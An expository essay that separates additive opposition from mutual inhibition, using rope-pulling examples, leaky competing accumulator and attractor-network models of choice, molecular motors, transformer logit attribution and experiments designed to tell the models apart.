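# Mutual inhibition or additive opposition: what makes a process a competition?

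## What separates rivals that suppress each other from contributions that only oppose?

Psychology, neuroscience and research on artificial neural networks all use the idea of competition between processes, which covers two arrangements that can look alike from outside. Two processes may push a shared result in opposite directions without affecting each other, or they may also weaken each other. Suppose two people pull a rope in opposite directions with forces of 2 and 1, for a net pull of 1. If neither affects the other, the stronger one still pulls with a force of 2 when the weaker one lets go. Now suppose they could pull with forces of 2.5 and 2 when alone, but each loses half a unit of force for every unit the other exerts. Together they settle at 2 and 1, which again gives a net pull of 1. But if the weaker one lets go, the stronger one rises to 2.5, and if the stronger one lets go,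 the weaker one rises from 1 to 2. An observer who sees only the rope can't tell the two cases apart while both people are holding on.

Two contributions of opposite sign are in additive opposition when they add up to one output and neither changes the other. In mutual inhibition, each rival lowers the other's activity over successive steps, in proportion to its own current activity.

Mill described additive opposition in *Of the Composition of Causes*, a chapter of his *System of Logic*, taking mechanical forces as the model case. In such cases, he wrote, "one cause never, properly speaking, defeats or frustrates another". If one force drives a body north and another drives it east, the body ends up where it would have been had the forces acted one after the other. The same is true of opposed causes. If a stream fills a reservoir while a drain empties it, the water level may never move,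 but the stream has still delivered all its water and the drain has removed just as much. Mill contrasted such sums with chemical combination, in which the laws of the separate ingredients stop holding. Mutual inhibition fits neither category well, because each rival follows a fixed law throughout, but how each one behaves under that law depends on the other's state.

Mill conceded in a footnote that he had simplified the reservoir. The drain runs more slowly when the water is low, so its flow depends on the water level, which in turn depends on the stream. The stream and the drain therefore interact, but the stream speeds the drain up rather than suppressing it.

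### Two criteria and four conditions

The weaker criterion for calling something a competition asks only for opposed contributions to a shared output. The stronger criterion asks for mutual inhibition, which comes to four conditions:

1. Each rival has a state of its own, which an observer could measure apart from the output.
2. A rival's activity lowers the other's state, and not only the output.
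3. The influence runs both ways.
4. The influence unfolds over steps, so that a suppressed rival suppresses less in return.

Requiring separate states rules out cases in which one quantity is described in two ways. *Disentangling Decision Models* (Teodorescu and Usher, 2013), which sorts psychological models of choice by the point at which competition enters them, gives an example in which a viewer judges whether a single line is closer to vertical or to horizontal. Tilting the line toward vertical necessarily reduces the support for horizontal, even if nothing in the viewer's head suppresses anything. If the viewer instead has to choose the more horizontal of two separate lines, an experimenter can change the support for one answer without changing the support for the other.

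The conditions on what acts on what are harder to apply, because a rival's input is easy to confuse with the rival itself. Many choice models give each option an accumulator, a running total of the evidence in its favour. In feedforward inhibition, each accumulator adds its own input and subtracts its rival's. With inputs of 2 and 1, one total grows by 1 at every step and the other shrinks by 1, however large the totals are, because the totals themselves don't interact. Teodorescu and Usher call this input competition. They reserve "response competition" for interactions whose strength is proportional to the totals, as in the leaky competing accumulator, a model in which the totals also decay. Response competition is still a broader category than mutual inhibition. It includes a model whose totals grow independently until the largest leads the next by a set margin, a stopping rule that compares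 the totals without suppressing any of them.

*Mechanisms of competitive selection*, a review of brain circuits that choose among options, separates feedforward from feedback inhibition on similar grounds. The strength of feedforward inhibition does not depend on its effect on the target, so only feedback inhibition meets the requirement that a suppressed rival suppress less in return. The review also warns that authors often use "mutual inhibition" and "lateral inhibition" without specifying which of the two they mean.

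The rope example illustrates that requirement. The two pullers start at their solo strengths of 2.5 and 2, then weaken each other to 1.5 and 0.75. Each now faces a weaker opponent, so both recover, to about 2.1 and 1.25, before weakening each other again. The swings shrink until their strengths settle at 2 and 1. Subtracting one solo strength from the other once would not produce those two numbers.

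Normalisation and one-way suppression also satisfy some of the conditions. Normalisation divides each of several values by a shared total, so raising one lowers the others' shares. Neuroscientists use a version of it to describe visual cells. *Perceptual resolution of ambiguity* gives a neuron's activity as its input divided by the sum of a constant and its neighbours' pooled activity. In one-way suppression, one process lowers another's activity or cancels its effect, but the second cannot act on the first.

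| Arrangement | Separate states | Lowers the other's state | Both ways | Over steps | Effect of removing one rival on the other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive opposition | Yes | No | No | No | None |
| Normalisation | Yes | Yes, its share | Yes | No | Its share rises |
| One-way suppression | Yes | Yes | No | No | The suppressed one rises; the suppressor stays the same |
| Mutual inhibition | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Each rises when the other goes |

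### The release test

The last column of the table gives the predictions for a release test, in which an experimenter removes or weakens one rival, checks whether the other's own activity rises, and then repeats the procedure with the roles reversed. Under additive opposition, the output always changes when one side disappears (from 1 to 2 in the rope example), so a change in output alone is not evidence of release. The same is true when a suppressor only cancels its target's effect further along, because removing the suppressor changes the output but not the target's activity.

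Normalisation passes the simple version of the test. Values of 2 and 1 have shares of two thirds and one third, and removing either value raises the other's share to 1. Weakening a rival slightly is more informative than removing it. If the weaker puller in the mutually inhibiting pair loses 0.3 of its solo strength, the stronger one is inhibited less and rises from 2 to 2.2. It then inhibits the weaker one more, so the weaker one falls by 0.4 in total, from 1 to 0.6. Under normalisation, the same cut lowers the weaker value before division by exactly 0.3 and leaves the other undivided value unchanged.

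The result also depends on what the experimenter removes. In the feedforward model above, cutting the rival's input makes the remaining total grow by 2 per step instead of 1, which looks like release from suppression. Freezing the rival's total while its input continues does not change the remaining total's growth.

Mutual suppression can also look one-way if it is tested only after the rivals have settled. Suppose the two pullers have solo strengths of 2 and 1 and follow the same rule as before. They settle at 2 and 0. Removing the loser then leaves the winner at 2, because a rival with no activity suppresses nothing, but removing the winner brings the loser back from 0 to 1.

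Inside cells, motor proteins haul cargo along filaments called microtubules, with most kinesins pulling toward one end and dynein toward the other. Müller, Klumpp and Lipowsky (2008), in *Tug-of-war as a cooperative mechanism for bidirectional cargo transport by molecular motors*, modelled a cargo with both kinds attached. The motors in the model affect each other only through the cargo they share, but the two sides still suppress each other, because an opposing load makes a motor more likely to fall off its track. The motors on one side share the load equally, so if one side happens to have fewer motors on the track, each of them bears more force and detaches sooner, which leaves still more force for the rest. This cascade continues until that side has no motors left on the track. With four motors on each side and values typical of kinesin, only one side was pulling about 90% of the time.

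The cascade occurs only if the motors can pull hard enough to dislodge their opponents. When Müller and colleagues made the motors weaker, both sides stayed on the track and the cargo barely moved, as one would naively expect of a tug-of-war. The motors were connected in the same way in both cases, but the ratio between the force at which a motor stalls and the force at which it lets go determined whether their opposition became mutual inhibition. We therefore can't tell which criterion a system meets just from a diagram of what pulls on what.

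The review *Bidirectional cargo transport* (2014) reports that in many experiments in cells, disabling one kind of motor reduced movement in both directions, a result known as the "paradox of co-dependence". None of the four arrangements in the table predicts this. Most likely, the two sides also help each other in some way, although Müller and colleagues had argued that their model could accommodate such findings. These experiments measured the movement of the cargo, which is the shared output, and not how many motors of the other kind were on the track. The cascade itself is also in some doubt. *Enhanced processivity and collective force production of kinesin-1 at low radial forces* reports that kinesin seldom detaches under an opposing load once experimenters minimise the upward pull from their measuring instrument. If this holds inside cells, kinesin is harder to dislodge than the cascade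 requires.

### One forward pass of a transformer

Applying the two criteria to a language model requires some knowledge of how it computes. Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and converts each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, each containing several attention heads and a small network called a multi-layer perceptron (MLP). The attention heads work in parallel and bring in information from the current and earlier positions in the text, while the MLP processes each position separately.

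Heads and MLPs do not replace the vector. As Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, set out, each adds its output to it. The running sum is the residual stream, and *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) writes it in the same form. For layer *l*:

*x*(*l*) = *x*(*l* − 1) + attention output + MLP output

After the last layer, a matrix converts the stream at the last position into logits, one raw score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function exponentiates each score and divides the result by the sum of all the exponentials, which gives probabilities that sum to 1. The model then samples the next token from among the likely ones, as Beckmann and Queloz (2025) explain for non-specialists in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*.

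A forward pass is one run of this procedure, and information moves through the layers in one direction. A head in layer 5 can change what a head in layer 9 receives, but the head in layer 9 cannot affect anything in layer 5, because layer 5 is computed first.

This design includes both additive opposition and normalisation. Because the final matrix is linear, Ferrando and colleagues can split any token's logit into one contribution from each head and each MLP, plus one from the original token vector. The split sets aside a rescaling step that most models apply to the stream. If one head contributes 2 to a token's logit and another contributes −1, together they contribute 1, as on the rope. Softmax is a normalisation. If only two tokens were possible, with logits of 2 and 1, their probabilities would be about 73% and 27%. Removing the less likely token would raise the other's probability to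 100% while its logit stayed at 2, so a rise in probability alone is not a sign of release.

Researchers nevertheless describe mechanisms inside these models as competing. Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, gave models a false statement such as "The capital of Poland is London" and wrote of "competition within the model" between the memorised answer and the one in the prompt. Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024) used the word in their title, *Competition of Mechanisms*. Their main measure is the amount a head or layer adds to the logit of the false answer minus the amount it adds to the logit of the true one. Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, used the same measure when they retested the earlier work.

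A difference of this kind shows which answer a component favours and by how much, but it would be the same whether or not the component had lowered the activity of any other component. The researchers also strengthened or weakened particular heads, but they then counted how often the model gave each answer, which is again a measure of the shared output. Such results meet the weaker criterion. To meet the stronger one, an experimenter would have to silence the mechanism behind each answer in turn and find that the mechanism behind the other answer became more active each time.

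## How does mutual inhibition work, and when does it reduce to subtraction?

The leaky competing accumulator is a widely used model of mutual inhibition from research on how people and animals choose between alternatives. Usher and McClelland introduced it in *The time course of perceptual choice* (2001).

In a typical experiment, a monkey or a person watches a cloud of dots on a screen. Some of the dots drift together to the left or right while the rest move at random, and the viewer has to report the direction of the drift. Each neuron in MT, a visual area of the brain, responds most strongly to motion in a particular direction. Its firing is noisy, so a reading taken at one instant is unreliable, but adding up readings over time averages out the noise.

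For two options, Bogacz, Brown and colleagues, in *The Physics of Optimal Decision Making* (2006), write the model as a pair of equations for the change in each accumulator over a short time d*t*:

change in *y*₁ = (−*k y*₁ − *w y*₂ + *I*₁) d*t* + noise

change in *y*₂ = (−*k y*₂ − *w y*₁ + *I*₂) d*t* + noise

Here *y*₁ and *y*₂ are the activities of two units, each representing a population of neurons that favours one answer. The inputs *I*₁ and *I*₂ are the average rates at which evidence for each answer arrives. Each unit loses activity in proportion to its own activity, at a rate set by the leak *k*, so a unit with no input and no rival decays to zero. It also loses activity in proportion to its rival's current activity, at a rate set by the inhibition *w*. The noise is drawn afresh at every instant, independently for each unit, and averages zero.

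Neurons cannot fire at a negative rate, so the model also needs a floor at zero. Usher and McClelland replaced any negative activity with zero before passing it to the rival. *Extending a biologically inspired model of choice* (Bogacz, Usher and colleagues, 2012) describes a simpler version that resets the activity itself to zero whenever it would go negative, and reports that the two versions behave very similarly. The examples below use the reset.

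These equations meet all four conditions for mutual inhibition. Each unit has its own activity, the term −*w y*₂ acts on *y*₁ itself rather than on a later output, both equations contain such a term, and the term shrinks when the other unit's activity does. The equations also fit the two people on the rope who weaken each other. They settle at the same values as two units with *k* = 1, *w* = 0.5 and inputs of 2.5 and 2.

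### When the leak is stronger than the inhibition

Take inputs of 2 and 1, with *k* = 1.5, *w* = 0.5 and no noise, and start both units at zero. Since there is no activity yet to leak or to inhibit with, the units start to grow at rates of 2 and 1. After about 1.1 units of time, unit 1 has reached 1 and unit 2 has reached 0.33. At that moment unit 2 gains 1 from its input, loses 0.5 through its leak and loses another 0.5 to its rival, so it stops growing. Unit 1 is still rising, and as it rises it pushes unit 2 back down. They come to rest at 1.25 and 0.25, where the losses of each unit equal its input:

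1.5 × 1.25 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 2

1.5 × 0.25 + 0.5 × 1.25 = 1

The inputs differ by a factor of two and the activities by a factor of five, so the inhibition has increased the contrast between the options without eliminating the weaker one.

Both halves of the release test succeed here. If an experimenter holds unit 1 at zero, unit 2 rises from 0.25 to 1 ÷ 1.5, or about 0.67. Holding unit 2 at zero raises unit 1 from 1.25 to 2 ÷ 1.5, or about 1.33. Unit 2 gains 0.42 and unit 1 only 0.08, because unit 2's weak activity had inhibited unit 1 very little. With noisy measurements, an experimenter could easily detect the larger effect, miss the smaller one and report one-way suppression.

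The units settle at activities of 1.25 and 0.25 from any starting point. An attractor is a state to which a system returns after a small disturbance, and with these settings the model has only one.

### When the inhibition is stronger than the leak

If we swap the two strengths, so that *k* = 0.5 and *w* = 1.5, and keep the inputs at 2 and 1, unit 2 rises from zero to about 0.17 and is back at zero by time 0.78, when unit 1 has reached only 1.19. No longer inhibited, unit 1 keeps rising until its leak balances its input, at 2 ÷ 0.5 = 4. Unit 2 still receives its input of 1, but inhibition of 1.5 × 4 = 6 holds it at zero. This pattern, in which one unit stays active and shuts the other down completely, is called winner-take-all.

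Both (4, 0) and (0, 2) are attractors, even though the second selects the option with half as much evidence. When unit 2 is at 2 and unit 1 is at zero, unit 2's leak of 0.5 × 2 exactly balances its input of 1. Unit 2 also inhibits unit 1 by 1.5 × 2 = 3, which is more than unit 1's input of 2, so unit 1 stays at zero.

The starting point determines which of the two the system reaches. Gains and losses also balance at (0.25, 1.25), but this balance is unstable. If unit 2 leads by slightly more than 1, its lead grows, and if it leads by slightly less, its lead shrinks and then reverses. When unit 1 starts at zero, unit 2 wins if it starts at 1.2 but loses if it starts at 0.8, so a head start can outweigh a twofold disadvantage in evidence.

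By the same arithmetic, changing a decision takes more input than making one. From an even start, unit 2 would win with any input above 2. Once the system has settled at (4, 0), unit 2 needs an input above 6 before it can rise. The same evidence can therefore produce different choices, depending on the state the system starts in.

This dependence on history also affects the release test. If an experimenter silences unit 1 after it has won, unit 2 climbs from zero towards 2, as the test requires. If the silencing lasts less than about 1.4 units of time, unit 2's activity is still below 1 when it ends, and unit 1 wins again. If it lasts longer, unit 2 remains the winner permanently, and unit 1 stays at zero even though it still receives its full input of 2. To compare the two halves of the test, the experimenter then has to restore unit 1 as the winner before reversing the roles, because otherwise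 the second half would test a different state of the system.

Deco, Rolls and colleagues (2013), in *Brain mechanisms for perceptual and reward-related decision-making*, describe such systems as a ball on a landscape. Attractors are valleys, and unstable balances are the hilltops or ridges between them. The settings with strong leak give one valley, and those with strong inhibition give two. Some networks have a third valley between the two, where neither option has won and both populations fire at a low rate. A network resting there stays undecided until noise carries it over one of the ridges. With only two valleys, it would roll towards a decision even without noise.

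### An attractor network built from model neurons

The leaky competing accumulator represents each population of neurons with a single number. *Probabilistic Decision Making by Slow Reverberation in Cortical Circuits* (Wang, 2002) instead simulated the individual neurons, with connections and time constants taken from physiological measurements. The network was meant to reproduce recordings from LIP, a brain area that helps plan eye movements, in monkeys doing the moving-dots task.

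In Wang's model, two groups of excitatory neurons compete, one for each direction of motion. Because excitatory neurons excite whatever they connect to, the groups inhibit each other indirectly. Both excite a shared pool of inhibitory neurons, which inhibits both groups. The neurons within each group also excite one another strongly, so the group can keep firing after its input stops.

When the stimulus begins, both groups fire faster, and so does the pool. After some hundreds of milliseconds, the groups' firing rates diverge. The network ends in one of two attractors, with one group firing at about 20 spikes a second and the other at about 3. The winner keeps firing through a two-second delay after the stimulus ends, which stores the decision. When Wang gave both groups inputs of equal average strength, each won about half of 1,000 trials. Removing all the random variation from the stimulus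 left this behaviour essentially unchanged, because most of the noise came from background activity inside the network.

Wang also tested how far the decision depended on the order of the evidence. With a weak signal favouring group A, the network chose A in 72% of trials. If the signal switched to favour B at the very beginning, the network chose A in 28%. This percentage rose in a straight line as the switch came later, up to about 600 or 700 milliseconds, as we would expect if the network added evidence for A and subtracted evidence for B. A switch after about 700 milliseconds made no difference, and the network still chose A in 72% of trials.

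Strong enough evidence could still reverse the choice late. When Wang switched the signal after one second, from a coherence of 6.4% to one above 70 to 80% (the share of dots moving coherently), the network always changed its choice. In the two-unit example, it took an input of 6 to displace a winner that an input slightly above 2 would have beaten at the start.

The gradual build-up depends on the groups' self-excitation and on slow connections between neurons. Without self-excitation, the effect of an input through the model's slowest connections fades in about 100 milliseconds. Self-excitation prolongs it by feeding activity back into the group, which replaces most of what is lost. Using a simplified linear version of the equations, Wang calculated that replacing 95% of the loss would extend the 100 milliseconds to two seconds. When he made self-excitation too weak, the network could integrate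 evidence for only 200 to 300 milliseconds and formed no lasting decision. Making it too strong led to earlier decisions and, with the weak signal, reduced accuracy from 72% to 60% of trials.

Wang wrote that feedback inhibition in the network "effectively provides a mechanism for input subtraction". This is accurate for the first few hundred milliseconds, which raises the question of how processes that inhibit each other can behave like a device that only subtracts one input from another.

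### Rewriting the equations

Bogacz and colleagues answer it by describing the two units in terms of the difference between their activities and the sum of their activities. Call the difference *D* = *y*₁ − *y*₂ and the sum *S* = *y*₁ + *y*₂. (They also divide both by the square root of 2, which only changes the scale.) For now, ignore the floor at zero. Subtracting the second of the original equations from the first gives the change in the difference, and adding them gives the change in the sum:

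change in *D* = [(*w* − *k*) *D* + *I*₁ − *I*₂] d*t* + noise

change in *S* = [−(*k* + *w*) *S* + *I*₁ + *I*₂] d*t* + noise

The inhibition term changes sign in the equation for *D* because unit 1 loses *w y*₂ and unit 2 loses *w y*₁, which adds *w*(*y*₁ − *y*₂) to the difference between them. Inhibition therefore widens any existing difference, while the leak narrows it.

Neither *D* nor *S* appears in the other's equation, so the two change independently, even though the units' activities affect each other. In both earlier examples, *k* + *w* = 2 and the inputs add up to 3, so *S* approaches 1.5. With the stronger leak, *D* changes at the rate −*D* + 1, so it approaches 1. With the stronger inhibition, the rate is *D* + 1, so *D* moves away from −1, and unit 2 wins only if it starts more than 1 ahead.

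If the leak and the inhibition are equal, the first term vanishes:

change in *D* = (*I*₁ − *I*₂) d*t* + noise

The difference between the units is now just the running sum of the difference between their inputs. This is the drift diffusion model, which psychologists have used since the 1960s to explain the speed and accuracy of simple choices. In this model, a single running total starts at zero, drifts towards the better-supported answer and fluctuates because of noise. The decision comes when the total reaches an upper or lower threshold.

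Higher thresholds make decisions slower and more accurate. With a drift of 1, noise of strength 1 and thresholds at 1 and −1, the formulas in Bogacz and colleagues give an error rate of about 12% and an average decision time of 0.76. Doubling the thresholds reduces the error rate to about 2% and raises the average time to 1.93. The model is the continuous form of a statistical test that Abraham Wald and George Barnard developed independently during the Second World War. No other test with the same error rate needs fewer observations on average. A brain that chose by balanced mutual inhibition would come close to this optimal test, which is part of the reason the reduction attracted attention.

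When *k* and *w* are unequal, how much a piece of evidence counts depends on when it arrives. If inhibition exceeds leak by 1, a brief burst of evidence affects the final difference 2.7 times as much as an identical burst one time unit later, because the gap it opened has had time to widen. If leak exceeds inhibition by 1, the earlier burst counts 0.37 times as much as the later one. Bogacz, Usher and colleagues call these primacy and recency effects. Either imbalance reduces accuracy, and when the viewer must answer at a fixed moment, an imbalance of a given size reduces it by the same amount in both directions.

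The difference depends on *w* and *k* only through *w* − *k*, so many pairs of values produce nearly the same choices. That is probably one reason researchers have had trouble estimating the leak and the inhibition together from behaviour, a problem that *Measuring Inhibition Using Evidence Accumulation Models* reports.

### How close the match is

Whether the two-unit model makes the same choices as the drift diffusion model depends on how a decision ends. If the viewer must answer when a signal is given, the model chooses the more active unit, so only the sign of *D* matters. A balanced pair of units then makes exactly as many errors as the drift diffusion model, whatever value *k* and *w* share.

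If viewers may answer whenever they are ready, a decision occurs when either unit reaches its own threshold. A unit's activity is half of *S* plus or minus half of *D*, so the sum also affects when it reaches that threshold. A threshold on one unit works as a threshold on the difference only if the sum settles quickly and stays nearly constant, which requires *k* and *w* to be large as well as equal. Bogacz and colleagues checked this by simulation, using parameters they had fitted to one participant in a moving-dots experiment. With *k* = *w* = 100, the two models produced almost the same error rates and decision times. With *k* = *w* = 1, most decisions ended before the sum had settled, and the results differed substantially.

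### Subtraction without any interaction

Feedforward inhibition, which subtracts the rival's input and not its activity, gets to the same place by a shorter route. With a weight *u* on the subtracted input and no leak, the equations are:

change in *y*₁ = (*I*₁ − *u I*₂) d*t* + noise

change in *y*₂ = (*I*₂ − *u I*₁) d*t* + noise

The difference grows at a rate of (1 + *u*)(*I*₁ − *I*₂) and the sum at a rate of (1 − *u*)(*I*₁ + *I*₂). When inhibition is at full strength, *u* = 1, the sum stays at zero and the difference accumulates 2(*I*₁ − *I*₂). The noise in each input passes through the same connections, so it also doubles, and adjusting the threshold cancels the factor of 2. The match with the drift diffusion model is then exact and does not require large parameters. Whatever one unit gains the other loses, so the two units represent a single quantity, much like the support for "vertical"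 and "horizontal" when a viewer judges a single tilted line.

The difference also accumulates *I*₁ − *I*₂ without any inhibition. If *k* and *w* are both zero, each unit adds up only its own input, which psychologists call the race model. When viewers choose at a signal, this model is exactly as accurate as the balanced model with strong inhibition. When they choose their own moment, it performs worse, because each unit has to reach the threshold regardless of the other's total. Of the six models that Bogacz and colleagues compared, it was the only one they could not reduce to drift diffusion in that case.

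So three different mechanisms can produce a difference that grows in the same way. With inputs of 2 and 1, no noise and no floor, they look like this from the inside:

| Mechanism | Growth of the difference per unit of time | Unit 2, left alone | Unit 2, with unit 1 held at zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced mutual inhibition (*k* = *w* = 1) | 1 | Rises to about 0.23, then falls | Rises to 1 and stays there |
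| Full feedforward inhibition (*u* = 1) | 2 (with doubled noise) | Falls by 1 per unit of time | Still falls by 1 per unit of time |
| Race (*k* = *w* = 0) | 1 | Rises by 1 per unit of time | Still rises by 1 per unit of time |

Only mutual inhibition passes the release test, and it does so even when the difference *D* is just a running total. The reduction to subtraction describes *D* and does not change how *y*₁ and *y*₂ interact.

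The shared inhibitory pool in Wang's network complicates matters further. Bogacz and colleagues write a linear version of it, in which each unit excites itself with strength *v* and the pool takes the same amount from both. If the pool reacts quickly, it closely tracks the sum of the two units' activities. Each unit then loses activity in proportion to its rival's, as in the leaky competing accumulator, and in proportion to its own, which adds to its leak. But subtracting one unit's equation from the other's cancels the pool:

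change in *D* = [(*v* − *k*) *D* + *I*₁ − *I*₂] d*t* + noise

The pool subtracts the same amount from both units, so it cannot change the difference between them. Self-excitation widens that difference, which becomes a running total when *v* = *k*, however strong the inhibition is. In this linear version, inhibition limits the sum of the two units' activity. One unit's rise can eliminate the other only if the model includes a nonlinearity, such as the floor at zero.

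### Where the subtraction breaks down

The reduction assumes that activities can fall below zero without limit. Bogacz and colleagues defend this by treating zero as a neuron's normal background firing rate, so that a small negative value means the neuron is firing more slowly than usual. This defense doesn't cover large negative values, because a neuron can slow down only until it stops firing.

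Suppose the floor is restored and the units are balanced, with *k* = *w* = 1 and inputs of 2 and 1. For the first 1.4 units of time, the difference between the two units grows at a constant rate of 1, as in the drift diffusion model. Unit 2 then reaches zero and stays there. Unit 1, now at about 1.4, no longer depends on unit 2 and approaches an attractor at 2, so the difference is no longer a running total of the evidence. Evidence for the losing side no longer counts against the winner unless it becomes strong enough to lift unit 2 off the floor.

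Without a floor, a unit that falls below zero excites its rival instead of inhibiting it, because the term −*w y*₂ becomes positive when *y*₂ is negative. Bogacz, Usher and colleagues found that this matters when there are more than two options. They simulated five units, only two of which received input. The three idle units fell further and further below zero and excited both of the others, including the one that was losing. Adding a floor removed this effect, so the time taken to choose between two supported options no longer depended on the number of idle ones. In a simulated motion task with ten directions, the floor shortened decisions by about 25% at the same error rate.

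With two options, the floor makes no difference as long as a decision comes before either unit reaches it. The weaker unit stays above zero only while the difference between the two units' activities is smaller than their sum, which settles at (*I*₁ + *I*₂) ÷ (*k* + *w*). Making *k* and *w* large helps the sum settle quickly, as required earlier, but it also lowers the level at which the sum settles, which leaves less room for the difference to grow. A brain can satisfy both requirements only if the inputs are strong enough. Bogacz, Usher and colleagues ran simulations with *k* = *w* = 10 and two pairs of inputs that differed by the same amount, which a pure subtraction would treat alike. Adding the floor did not affect performance with inputs of 4.41 and 3, but it slowed decisions with inputs of 2.41 and 1.

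Networks such as Wang's have stronger nonlinearities than a floor. Roxin and Ledberg (2008), in *Neurobiological Models of Two-Choice Decision Making*, showed that a broad class of winner-take-all networks nonetheless reduces to an equation in one variable. The reduction holds near the point at which the undecided state stops being stable. There, every other aspect of the network's activity settles quickly, and what remains is a slow movement in which one population gains while the other loses. If *X* stands for the position along this path, its rate of change has the form

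*η*(*I*₁ − *I*₂) + *μ*(*I* − *I*c) *X* + *γX*³ + noise

where *I* is the input common to both populations, *I*c is the critical level of that input, and *η*, *μ* and *γ* are constants that depend on the network. The first term is the familiar subtraction. The second does the work that (*w* − *k*)*D* did in the linear model, except that its sign now depends on how much input the populations share. Below the critical level, a small lead shrinks, and above it a small lead grows. Strong self-excitation makes *γ* positive, in which case a lead that has become large grows faster still.

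A rivalry can therefore be reduced to a single variable without being reduced to subtraction. In Roxin and Ledberg's equation, adding the same amount to both inputs makes decisions faster and less accurate. The same addition has no effect in the drift diffusion model, whose only input is the difference between the two. Deco and colleagues point out that experimenters might use this contrast to distinguish linear from nonlinear models.

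### Which quantities count as the rivals

Replacing *y*₁ and *y*₂ with their difference *D* and sum *S* loses no information, because we can recover the two activities from *D* and *S*. The same linear system can therefore be described either as two activities that inhibit each other or as a difference and a sum that do not affect each other. The equations alone give no reason to prefer either description.

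The change of variables also works in the opposite direction. Imagine two unconnected buckets, each leaking in proportion to the water in it. The first receives 3 litres a minute and leaks at a rate of 2, so it settles at 1.5 litres. The second receives 1 litre a minute and leaks at a rate of 1, so it settles at 1 litre. Now let *a* be half the total amount of water and *b* half the difference, first bucket minus second. A little algebra gives

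change in *a* = (−1.5 *a* − 0.5 *b* + 2) d*t*

change in *b* = (−1.5 *b* − 0.5 *a* + 1) d*t*

These are the same equations as in the first worked example, with the same coefficients, and *a* and *b* again settle at 1.25 and 0.25. In the equations, half the total and half the difference inhibit each other, but no water passes between the buckets, and nobody would call this a competition. If the form of the equations were enough to establish mutual inhibition, we could find it in almost any pair of independent quantities that decay at different rates.

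Nonlinearity gives one reason to prefer a particular description. The amount of water in a bucket can't fall below zero, but half the difference between two buckets can pass from positive to negative with no change in the rules. In the leaky competing accumulator, *y*₁ and *y*₂ stop at zero, and either one triggers a response on reaching a threshold. One can still describe the system by its difference and sum, but they no longer evolve separately, because how the difference changes depends on whether it has become as large as the sum. The rules remain simple over the whole range if they are stated for the units rather than for the difference and sum. Recordings can provide this evidence only if they include times when the system reaches a floor or some other nonlinearity.

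Interventions give a more direct reason. An experimenter can empty the first bucket and keep it empty without touching the second, and the level in the second doesn't change. To hold *a* at zero while leaving *b* free to respond, the experimenter would have to adjust both buckets continually, and one of them would need to contain a negative amount of water. By contrast, an experimenter can silence one population of neurons without directly manipulating the other, and if the other then fires faster, the first was suppressing it. Changing the difference between the two populations' activity while leaving the sum alone would require raising one and lowering the other by the same amount at the same time.

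The release test relies on interventions of this kind, so it presupposes that someone has identified parts that can be altered one at a time. Its result also depends on which other parts the experimenter leaves free to respond. In Wang's network, silencing one group relieves the other only because the inhibitory pool then becomes less active. If the experimenter held the pool's activity constant, neither group would inhibit the other.

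## Which experiments can tell mutual inhibition from subtraction?

Most experiments on decision-making record only what people choose and how long they take, which is poor evidence of whether the processes behind a choice suppress each other. Teodorescu and Usher point out that models with and without competition fit most published results reasonably well, and that comparisons between them have found only small differences in fit. A good fit doesn't favour either mechanism if both produce nearly the same data, a problem psychologists call model mimicry.

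In *The Tweedledum and Tweedledee of dynamic decisions*, Kvam (2024) divides the main models into two families. Relative-evidence models, such as the drift diffusion model, track the balance of support between two options, while absolute-evidence models track the support for each option separately. The standard example of an absolute-evidence model is the independent race, which psychologists have used to model word recognition, the stopping of actions, and simple perceptual choices.

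Race and diffusion models can accumulate evidence identically and differ only in their stopping rule. Kvam plots the evidence for one option on the horizontal axis and the evidence for the other on the vertical axis, so that a decision becomes a path across the plane. A race ends when the path crosses either of two perpendicular lines, and a diffusion process ends when it crosses either of two parallel lines. *Time-varying boundaries for diffusion models of decision making and response time* (Zhang, Lee and colleagues, 2014) presents a way to find moving boundaries that make a diffusion model equivalent to an accumulator model.

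Neither a race nor a standard diffusion process contains mutual inhibition. To support mutual inhibition, an experiment therefore has to show that the rivals are not independent, and that they are linked by suppression rather than by subtraction or a stopping rule that compares their totals.

### A stronger rival and a head start

Teodorescu and Usher looked for changes to a task that would make some models predict faster responses and others slower ones. They began with two runners who cannot affect each other. Suppose the favourite finishes in 10 seconds half the time and in 14 seconds otherwise. Against an opponent who always takes 15 seconds, she wins every race and averages 12 seconds. Against one who always takes 13, the race ends after either 10 or 13 seconds, for an average of 11.5. The better opponent shortens the average race by winning when the favourite is slow, an effect known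 as statistical facilitation. The favourite's average winning time also falls, from 12 seconds to 10, because she now loses her slow races.

Now suppose an opponent who stays close can slow the favourite by pulling on her shirt. If the better opponent delays her by 2 seconds, she finishes in 12 or 16 seconds, and the race lasts 12.5 seconds on average. Strengthening the weaker option should therefore speed up responses in an independent race, but it can slow them when the options compete.

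This test would not work with the usual moving-dots display, which, like a single tilted line, weakens the evidence for one answer whenever it strengthens the evidence for the other. If the inputs to an independent race change from 2 and 1 to 1.8 and 1.2, the favourite slows down because its own input is weaker, so slower responses would not be evidence of competition. Teodorescu and Usher therefore used separate patches of light, and kept them well apart because neighbouring cells early in the visual system can inhibit each other before any decision process begins.

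Their other argument distinguishes competition between inputs from competition between accumulated totals. In their example, two scientists race to publish a set number of papers, and each always reviews the other's work negatively. If a reviewer's opinion counts in proportion to her past publications, giving the slower scientist a head start lets her obstruct her rival more, so the contest takes longer. If it counts according to how recently she last published, the head start brings her closer to winning without helping her obstruct her rival, so the contest is shorter on average.

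The table compares the decision times the models predict without noise, for inputs of 2 and 1 and a threshold of 1. The normalised race divides each input by the sum of both. In max-minus-next, the totals grow independently until the largest leads the next by a set margin, here also 1. The leaky competing accumulator has leak and inhibition both set to 1.

| Model | Original inputs | Rival's input raised to 1.5 | Rival starts at 0.25 | Both inputs multiplied by 1.5 |
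|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent race | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Normalised race | 1.50 | 1.75 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| Feedforward inhibition | 1.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Max-minus-next | 1.00 | 2.00 | 1.25 | 0.67 |
| Leaky competing accumulator | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.45 |

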